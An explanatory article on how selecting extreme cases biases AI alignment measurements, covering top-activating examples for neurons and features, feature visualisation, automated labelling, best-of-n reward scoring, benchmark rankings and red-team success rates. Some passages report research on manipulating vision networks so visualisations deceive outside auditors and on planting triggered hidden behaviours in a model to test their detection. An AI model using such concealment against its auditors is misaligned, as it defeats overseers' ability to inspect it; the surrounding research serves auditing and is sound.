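# How selecting extreme cases biases measurements of AI alignment

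## What goes wrong when a measurement looks only at extreme cases?

AI alignment research studies whether AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to make them do so. Nobody can read a modern system's aims off its code, so much of this research measures what the system does on some set of cases and generalises from them. A random sample of the inputs a system receives in use gives evidence about its typical behaviour. Several standard methods instead select extreme cases, meaning those that score highest or lowest on some quantity.

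Most of these methods concern language models, which handle text in small pieces called tokens. Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different tries, so a claim about what a model does is usually a claim about how often it does it.

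A neuron is a unit in the network that computes a number, its activation, for each token or image. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, roughly a weighted combination of many neurons, that researchers take to stand for a concept such as legal language. Features have activations too. To find out what a neuron or feature stands for, researchers often run a large body of text through the model and read the few passages that activate it most.

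A reward model is a separate model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use its scores as a stand-in for quality because asking people about every answer would be slow and expensive. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, for example by giving weapon-making instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. People or other AI systems can do the searching, and they mostly report the worst of what they find.

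All of these practices rank cases on some quantity (activation, reward score, harmfulness) and examine only the top. This can distort a measurement in three ways, which need different remedies. First, the top cases may be genuine but unlike the rest. Second, if the ranking quantity is noisy, the top score is too high. Third, the maximum rises with the number of cases searched, so it depends on the size of the search as well as on the system.

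### Genuine cases that differ from the rest

Suppose 90% of the passages in a body of text are prose and 10% are computer code. A neuron has the same average activation on both, but the standard deviation of its activation is twice as large on code. If the activations on each are normally distributed, about one passage in 430 has an activation more than four prose standard deviations above the average, and 99% of those passages are code. A researcher who read only those passages would conclude that the neuron detects code, although its activation on typical code is no higher than on typical prose.

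If the researcher ran the same passages again, the same ones would come out on top, so the problem in this example is not measurement error. A larger body of text would make the problem worse, because the top twenty passages would be more extreme, and code is even more dominant among more extreme passages. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes the general pattern. When two populations differ a little in average or spread, the imbalance between them grows as the threshold rises, until one population can supply nearly all the cases above it. The remedy is to examine cases from the rest of the range. It is an empirical question how badly the problem affects real neurons, and whether labels written from top examples fit the rest of a sparse autoencoder feature's activity.

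### Inflated scores

Noise adds a different problem, and the statistics behind it go back to studies of heredity. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton described his earlier finding that large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves, while very small seeds produced larger ones. To test this in people, he compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, and averaged each pair of parents. Children of unusually tall parents were tall, but on average they deviated from the typical height only two-thirds as much as their parents did. Galton's explanation was that children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and that this dilutes the effect of their parents' unusual height.

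The same records showed that the parents of unusually tall men deviated from average height only a third as much as the men themselves, which dilution cannot explain. (The fraction is smaller than in the other direction because an average of two heights varies less than a single height.) Galton had a better explanation for this, which was that people of middling height are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the exceptional son of rather ordinary parents than the average son of exceptional ones. Regression to the mean does not require heredity. It appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated and someone picks cases that are extreme on one of them. When a scorer is noisy, the highest scores go far more often to good answers that were scored too high than to superb answers that were scored accurately.

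A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let each answer have a true quality T, and let the scorer add an error E. Both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score S = T + E then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since T and E have the same distribution, nothing in the score distinguishes one from the other, and on average each contributes half of it. In general, the expected quality behind a score s is

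E[T | S = s] = s × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)).

Hu and Tang (2026) use the same ratio in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* to give the share of the top candidate's measured lead over its rivals that is real.

The remaining step is to find the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, which has no simple exact formula. Branwen's table of computed values gives 1.54 standard deviations for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying the expected maximum by √2 gives the average top score, and the average true quality behind it is half that score.

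| Answers drawn (n) | Expected maximum of n standard normals | Average top score | Average true quality of the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Selecting the top-scoring answer does find a good one, since a quality of 1.77 would rank among the best 4% or so. But its score of 3.55 is twice its quality, and it is probably not the best of the hundred. The best answer's quality would average 2.51. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.71 in this model, but in Branwen's simulations the correlation had to reach about 0.91 before the top-scoring item of 100 had an even chance of being the best.

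Economists call this inflation the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971, and *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their argument. Several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, and each has an unbiased estimate of that worth. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of several unbiased estimates is probably too high. Capen and his colleagues thought this might explain why leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly since 1950.

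The evidence from the oil leases is mixed. Thaler reports two later analyses. One found an average loss of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases. The other, with different assumptions about prices and discounting, found that the companies had made money, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less. A classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson gives clearer evidence. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students' average guess at the value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the true value.

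Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens without an auction, when a single decision maker compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The expected shortfall is largest when the options' true values are close together. For three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, according to a published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). It falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart (the original paper gave 0.22), and to 0.21 when they lie two apart. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, before comparing the options. In the model above, that means halving every score.

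Public rankings of language models meet these conditions, since many entries compete and the leading scores are close. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the 173 entries on each subset, and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the size of the subsets, they estimated that luck accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the leading score of 79.2%. That is more than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

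These figures assume that the tasks are a sample from a larger pool of work and that the reader cares about the pool. For someone interested only in those 500 tasks, this kind of sampling luck does not arise. For everyone else, adding tasks reduces the inflation, but it shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the benchmark private does not help, because the bias comes from sampling and would be there even if no developer had ever tuned a model to the test.

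Inflation can be much larger when the test is small and selection happens repeatedly. Hu and Tang ran loops in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, a program scored them on a fixed set of questions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. In a study they preregistered, the loops' final scores exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

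Keeping only apparent improvements makes the overstatement worse. A rewrite that lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise can pass only if noise raises its score by more than that. Hu and Tang calculate that when such rewrites pass, noise has raised their scores by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. The program's log would then record an average gain of about half a standard deviation for changes that lowered performance by one standard deviation.

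Fresh data removes most of this error. Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose the winner and the other half to measure it again, and found an average error of 2.38 points in the winning score. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions never used for selection were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Errors in a reward model are harder to detect because they are often consistent. If the model overrates an answer once, it will probably do so again, so a second score from the same model doesn't reveal the mistake. The effect of best-of-n selection on real quality therefore depends on how the reward model errs, and finding that out requires a better measure of quality.

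### Search effort

Even if the scores contain no error, the second column of the table rises from 1.54 for ten cases to 3.24 for a thousand. If two red teams tested the same model with the same kind of prompts, one trying ten and the other a thousand, the second team's worst case would be more than twice as far from the average as the first team's. A reader who saw only the two worst cases might conclude that the teams had tested different models. The expected maximum of n standard normals grows without limit as n increases, but slowly, because it never exceeds √(2 ln n).

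Galton also noticed that the children of one gifted couple are more likely to be gifted than those of a mediocre couple, but that the ablest child of the gifted couple will probably be less gifted than the ablest of all the children of very many mediocre couples. The number of bidders matters in the same way in auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, quoted by Thaler, write that a bidder may feel fine about beating two or three others, but "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?" Experiments by Kagel and Levin suggest that people do not adjust for the number of rivals. Groups of three to five bidders made profits on average, while groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost money.

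For events that either happen or do not, such as a model's complying with a harmful request, the arithmetic is short. If the event has probability p on one try, it fails to happen with probability 1 − p. It fails to happen on all of k independent tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% in ten tries, 63% in a hundred and more than 99.99% in a thousand. It reaches 50% at 69 tries. Both 1% and 63% are correct attack success rates for the same model, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows how many tries it covers.

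The formula assumes that tries are independent, and often they aren't. If one prompt in a hundred always produces the harmful answer and the other 99 never do, a tester who picks a prompt at random and tries it once succeeds 1% of the time, as before. Trying that same randomly picked prompt a hundred times leaves the chance of at least one success at 1%, whereas picking a prompt at random for each of the hundred tries raises it to 63%. Extrapolating from one try to many therefore requires knowing whether the variation is between prompts or between answers to the same prompt.

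### When the extreme is what matters

Selecting extreme cases is the right design when the question is about extremes. If a developer claims that no prompt will get a certain pathogen's recipe out of a model, one prompt that does so refutes the claim, however unusual the prompt is. Random sampling is a poor way to find such a prompt. If one prompt in a million triggers the failure, a thousand random prompts have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, yet a service that handles a million random prompts a day has a 63% chance of at least one failure daily. People who want the recipe also won't choose their prompts at random, so a test that imitates their search measures the threat better than an average over ordinary use does.

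The extreme case also matters when selection is part of the product. If a company shows users only the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the quality of that answer matters more than the average quality of all 100. The company still has to measure that answer's quality by some means other than the score used to select it.

A measurement of extreme cases needs a definite estimand, the exact population quantity it is meant to estimate. "The worst case" is rarely definite enough. If the harmfulness of a system's outputs followed a normal distribution, it would have no maximum, so the worst output found would depend on how many outputs someone examined. The expected harmfulness of the worst output from 10,000 prompts drawn from a week of user traffic is a definite estimand that a second team could check.

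## What do a neuron's strongest examples show?

To label a neuron from its strongest examples, researchers run a large collection of text, called a corpus, through the language model and record the neuron's activation on every token. Then they sort the passages by the highest activation in each, read the top ten or twenty, and look for what they have in common. If nearly all of these passages are legal contracts, the researchers label the neuron "legal language". The procedure for a feature is the same, except that they record how strongly the model's activity points along the feature's direction. For a vision model, the corpus is a collection of photographs.

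Researchers can also construct an input instead of searching for one. In vision models they call this feature visualisation. They start from an image of random noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation. They then adjust all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeat both steps thousands of times. Without constraints, this tends to produce noisy-looking images, so researchers add some that favour recognisable pictures. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, illustrate the method's appeal with a neuron that detects feathers. Its top photographs would mostly show birds, so a reader could not tell whether the neuron was responding to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A constructed image should contain only what raises the activation.

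### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested the search procedure on BERT, an early language model. BERT's final layer has 768 neurons, so it represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

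In the Quora corpus, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were sentences about historical events that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels have nothing in common. Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

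As a control that later work has often repeated, they also tested random directions, each a mixture of all 768 neurons with randomly chosen weights. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw.

| Sentences shown to annotators | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
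|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators found patterns just as often for random directions, the table's middle row, as for BERT's neurons. Without that row, the table would look like good evidence that the neurons encode concepts, since annotators found patterns in 80% of the neurons' sets and only 14% of the random sets. But there is no reason to think training stored a concept along a direction whose weights came from a random number generator, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten is weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. It isn't evidence against that either, because a neuron that did encode a concept could produce the same kind of list.

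The samples were small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The counts imply 95% intervals of roughly 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top examples and random sentences is well supported, but the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

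### Where the patterns come from

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each corpus covers a narrow slice of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's 768 numbers, so the top sentences in different corpora come from different regions of the model's activity. The ranges of the top ten activations in two corpora overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Pooling the two corpora would then have produced a top ten from only one of them and hidden the conflict.

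The second cause explains why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so sentences on one topic form clusters. The sentences furthest along a direction often belong to the same cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the corpus, then scored how far the two distributions overlapped. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. Both scores are low, but the difference was statistically significant.

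The third cause is that annotators sometimes saw patterns that were not there. The six annotators differed widely in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

The researchers also considered whether a few strange sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora corpus, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of sentences took up 48% of all top-ten places. Someone examining the neurons one by one would keep seeing the same sentences. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most atypical 1% of sentences, and when they removed 10%.

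The researchers used the whole range of activations to find some directions in BERT that did have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, they ranked all the sentences by activation, divided them into fifths, and counted how often a given word appeared in each fifth. If the word and the neuron were unrelated, the count would rise or fall steadily across all five groups only 1.7% of the time. It did so for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs, depending on the corpus. For about 1.6% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in all four corpora, which would almost never happen by chance. A top-ten list can easily miss such a trend, because most sentences involve several concepts and the ones at the top may share a different one. The researchers recommend testing any proposed meaning on more than one dataset.

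### Random controls on newer methods

Many researchers now study features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. These features are usually easier to label than neurons. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained control autoencoders in which they fixed the features' directions or activation patterns at random, or kept the directions close to their random starting values. On a test of how well a written label predicts a feature's activity, these controls scored almost as well as normal autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90).

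In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings, the labelling scores were similar to those for trained models.

Neither control removes everything that was learned. Shi and colleagues note that Korznikov's team still trained the thresholds and some of the weights in their restricted autoencoders. Shi's survey also describes a test of whether editing a few features changes a model's behaviour predictably. Autoencoders with random directions did markedly worse on it than normal ones. The random controls are therefore evidence against treating a good label as proof that the model uses a feature, but they do not show that the features are worthless.

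### Images that a network never meets

The images constructed by feature visualisation may also be unlike anything the network receives in use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that these images can misrepresent what a unit detects in photographs. (A unit in a vision model is a neuron, or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image.) They added a unit to Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs. The new unit copied an existing feather detector when the input was a photograph, and a doughnut detector when the input was an image produced during feature visualisation. A small added classifier distinguished the two kinds of input with 99.49% accuracy and switched off the pathway meant for the other kind.

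Visualising the new unit would have produced an image of a doughnut, although on photographs the unit responded only to feathers. The researchers did the same for every unit in the last layer, and in one version the visualisations showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second manipulation needed no classifier. Feature visualisation usually pushes activations far above any that photographs produce, so the researchers added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds that natural range. They used this method in another network, ResNet-50, to make all 512 units in one layer produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. A developer could use either manipulation to deceive an outside auditor, though the researchers meant them mainly as proof that visualisations and ordinary behaviour can be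 unrelated.

To test whether something similar happens in a network that nobody has tampered with, the researchers compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualisations of the same class. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity as a correlation and rescaled it so that 1 meant the visualisation was as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 meant it was no more similar to them than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas are. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

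The mismatch extended beyond the early layers into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since they respond to simple things like texture, and a visualisation can have odd textures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples alongside it. They add that real examples are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate those too.

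### How little a maximum guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can make it reliable for every network. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, described by d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualisation works perfectly, returning the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. A user can then apply any rule to predict f for every other image from these four items.

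One rule is to ignore the images and always guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max. Its error can never exceed (f_max − f_min)/2. The first theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any f, there is another function f′ that has exactly the same visualisation, and for which the prediction P is wrong on some image x by at least half the range:

|f′(x) − P(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

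For example, suppose that a function f of one input never decreases, that f(0) = 0 and that f(1) = 1. It might stay near 0 until just before the end and then jump to 1, or jump to nearly 1 at the start and stay there. The maximum and minimum are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether f(0.5) is close to 0 or 1.

The theorem holds even if the user knows that f is a neural network, a network trained to minimise its error on a dataset, a function made of linear pieces, or an increasing function. A second theorem concerns the easier task of predicting whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No rule can guarantee a correct prediction for any of these classes or for convex functions. If the user knows a limit on how steeply f can change, a guarantee for the easier task is possible, but only when the limit is low.

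Visualisation is fully reliable only for constant functions and for linear functions of one input. With two inputs, it is not fully reliable even for a linear function. If f has its minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and its maximum of 1 at (1, 1), its value at (1, 0) could be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the weight on each input.

These are worst-case results. They show that some function fits the visualisation but makes the prediction wrong on some image. Predictions could still be good for most images and most units in real networks. The theorems also assume that the user sees one maximum and one minimum, so they exclude the information that examples from the middle of the range would add. Experiments are needed to determine how much top examples help in practice.

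### What people can predict from top examples

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activated a unit in Inception-V1 extremely strongly or extremely weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time after studying real photographs, 82% after studying constructed images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had no examples. People who knew the field did no better than people who did not. Participants did slightly better on units the researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on units chosen at random, but the difference was not statistically significant.

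Top examples carry information about a unit. But Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, so they also chose the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. The 92% accuracy therefore measures how well top examples predict other top examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment online with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine vision models. Accuracy was about 80% when the examples were real photographs. For two of the models, they then kept the examples the same but used less extreme test photographs, drawn from the 99th, then the 95th and then the 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. When the examples were constructed images, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

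A photograph at the 99th percentile is still a strong example by ordinary standards. In a dataset of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the unit more. The researchers checked whether units had a separate group of very strong activations with its own meaning, which would have made the harder test unfair. They found no such group, as activations tailed off smoothly. They also could not predict which units people would do much worse on in the harder test, because the size of the drop had little to do with how well people had done on the easy version.

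People also learn little from top examples about which part of an image activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered a square patch in one of two places. Participants judged which version activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time whether they had studied real photographs or constructed images, and 60% of the time with no examples. Constructed images were supposed to be better at isolating the cause of an activation, but they had no advantage over real photographs on this test.

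### Writing text to order

For language models, researchers long relied mainly on searching a corpus, because text is harder to adjust step by step than pixels are. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe a way to construct text that still reads normally. They copied Qwen3.6-27B and trained the copy to take a direction as input and write text that activates it in the original model. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and matching text. It then wrote new text and was rewarded for how closely the original model's activity on that text aligned with the direction. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

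The researchers tested the system on 512 sparse autoencoder features that were not used to train it. They compared it with a search through 10 million tokens of web text.

| Texts written per feature | Strongest text activates the feature | Strongest text beats the best passage in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 31% |
| 64 | 94% | 46% |

(Comparing each feature's average best-of-eight activation with the corpus gives 30% of features.) The strongest activation in a corpus is therefore only the strongest found so far, and often isn't the neuron's maximum.

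The system did worst on rare features. With eight texts, it activated features in the rarest quarter only 62% of the time, compared with 97% or 98% in the other three quarters. For 6.5% of all features, none of the 64 texts worked. Features that track position in lists and tables failed far more often than features for topics. The researchers suspect that a feature's direction alone sometimes carries too little information about the context that activates the feature.

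The system was much better than corpus search at identifying steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to push its output towards some concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built vectors for 334 known concepts. For each one, they showed a language model eight texts and asked it to pick the right concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with the constructed texts and 61.4% of the time with the top passages from the corpus. With only one constructed text, it chose correctly 93.7% of the time.

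The researchers also planted hidden behaviours in the model, such as answering with words like "rage" and "hate" whenever Norway came up. They then gave the system the direction that the planted change added to the model's activity. When the trigger was an ordinary word, the system named the hidden response in 85% of its texts, compared with 2% for corpus search. Web text is unlikely to contain a strong example of a newly created direction.

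Corpus text worked better for describing features. The researchers gave a language model 16 top examples of each feature and asked it for a label, then tested whether the label fit other passages that activate the feature. Labels based on constructed text were too narrow, fitting only 38% of those passages, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus text. They did produce fewer false alarms, correctly ruling out 99% of the passages that did not activate the feature, compared with 91% for labels based on corpus text.

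For example, the strongest constructed text for one feature activated it at 16.98, above the corpus maximum of 15.71. But the top constructed texts were all variations on a sentence about an analysis that identified many known compounds, and the resulting label described that template. The corpus passages were more varied and led to a label about scientific discoveries in general, which classified passages with 88% accuracy, against 62% for the narrower label. The researchers chose this feature from those on which corpus text did clearly better. On a feature for forms of the word "perpetuate", which they chose as a good case for their system, the constructed text led to the better label.

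The texts are narrow because training rewards the single best-aligned text and does not reward variety. One vivid example can reveal a steering vector's concept, but a feature's label has to cover all the contexts in which the feature is active. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 texts raised average accuracy only from 68% to 69%, compared with 81% for corpus text.

Part of the gap may arise because the test passages were web text, which favours labels based on web text, and because the corpus examples were nearly twice as long in total. But the labels based on corpus text also came from the 16 strongest passages, and they had a similar weakness. They matched only 37% of the passages that activated a feature most weakly.

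## Do labels written from top examples fit the rest of a feature's activity?

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to read examples of each, so researchers have a language model write the labels. This is called automated interpretability. One model reads passages that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label. A second model sees only the label and some new passages, and predicts how the feature responds to them. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labelling a million features at $200.

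Researchers choose one set of passages for writing a feature's label and another for scoring it. If both sets contain only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the label can score well without describing most of the feature's activity.

### How the scores work

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. To score each label by simulation, they gave GPT-4 the label and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

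Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually score each label on only a few passages. According to Paulo and colleagues, the standard choice is a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the strongest passages with randomly drawn ones. Including so many strong passages makes the score less noisy for the same amount of compute, but also biases it.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on legal contracts and 1 on business letters, and letters make up 90% of the passages that activate it. (For simplicity, each passage has one activation instead of one per token.) The strongest passages are all contracts, so the first model writes the label "legal contracts". The scoring sample contains five contracts and five letters, and the second model uses the label to predict 10 for every contract and 0 for every letter. The correlation is 1, even though the label is wrong about 90% of the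 passages that activate the feature. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The predictions and the activations are both higher for contracts than for letters, so predicting 0 instead of 1 for every letter doesn't lower the correlation.

Simulation can also favour labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open-source labelling software, gave the example in 2024 of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label mentions only "stop", the second model can predict activation on every "stop" and still score well, because passages that activate the feature rarely contain "stop" in other contexts. Catching this error requires testing the label on passages that do not activate the feature.

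Paulo and colleagues use two tests that include such passages. In detection, the scoring model reads a label and a shuffled set of passages, and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scoring model decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Guessing gives a score of about 50% on either test. Each test costs less than a fifth as much as simulation, so researchers can afford to test passages from the whole range of activations.

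Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and do not seem to be worse tests. When people rated how well 81 labels matched the text, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection also catch different errors. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise such verbs when they were marked, but nearly every passage contains one, so the label did not help it pick out the right passages.

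### Labels tested on the whole range

Paulo and colleagues studied more than 500 features to find out which passages make the best labels. For each feature, a language model read 40 short passages and wrote a label. They compared labels written from the passages that activated the feature most strongly with labels written from passages across the whole activation range. They tested every label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The activating passages included ten from each activation decile, so the average over them estimates how well a label fits a random passage that activates the feature.

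With labels written from top examples, the scoring model more often ruled out passages that did not activate the feature (higher specificity), but it also more often missed passages that did (lower sensitivity). Accuracy on activating passages fell towards the lower deciles for every kind of label, and fell fastest for labels written from top examples. Overall, these labels scored worse on both detection and fuzzing.

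For example, when the labelling model saw the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it saw passages from across the feature's full range of activation, it wrote a label that also covered zones, cushions, film buffs and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74.

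Sampling the whole range can also produce a poor label. Another feature's strongest passages described food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89 on detection. Given passages from the whole range, the labelling model missed this pattern and generated a label stating that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That label fits almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

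Broad sampling does better partly because of how the test is designed. Labels written from the whole range of activations should do well on passages from that range, as EleutherAI noted when it found the same pattern in GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues add that they would have missed the weakness of top-example labels if they had scored labels only on the most activating passages. The better label therefore depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. Learning what an activating passage usually contains requires the broader sample, but the narrower label may be better for learning what activates the feature most strongly.

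Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also makes it look more useful for finding activating text than it is. Suppose a label has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so its accuracy on this test is 87.5%. Outside the test, activating passages are rare. If one passage in 10,000 activates the feature, then out of a million passages the label would fit 80 activating ones and about 50,000 non-activating ones. Only about one in 600 of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature. The random non-activating passages in the test are also easy to rule out, because few of them come close to the concept. A random passage seldom contains the word "stop", for example, so it rarely tests whether "don't" has to come first.

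Labels written from the whole range had median scores of about 0.75 on the two tests. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, and labels for an untrained autoencoder scored about 0.55. This last result is compatible with the finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders trained on random language models can score about as well as those trained on real ones, because their autoencoders had been trained. Even a random language model produces different activity for different words, so an autoencoder can learn features for particular words from it. The score of 0.55 therefore shows that a good label requires some structure in the feature, but not that the structure comes from anything the language model learned.

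Some labels fail because they describe a concept when the feature responds to a string of letters. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. One feature labeled "references to coffee" also activated on the word "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Another, labeled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated as readily on text about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset. A third feature, from an earlier layer and also labeled as being about coffee, fit its label and activated on German and Japanese text about coffee too. Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

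### Does a feature activate whenever its label fits?

The tests so far start from the feature and ask whether the label fits the text that activates it. Someone who uses a feature to detect a concept needs the reverse. The two quantities are

P(label fits | feature is active) and P(feature is active | label fits).

The probability that a label fits a passage that activates the feature can be very different from the probability that a passage fitting the label activates the feature. If a feature activates on half of all passages about watermelons and on nothing else, the label "watermelons" fits every passage that activates it, so the first probability is 100%, but the second is only 50%. Reading activating examples, whether strong or weak, cannot reveal the other half of the watermelon passages, because the feature is inactive on them.

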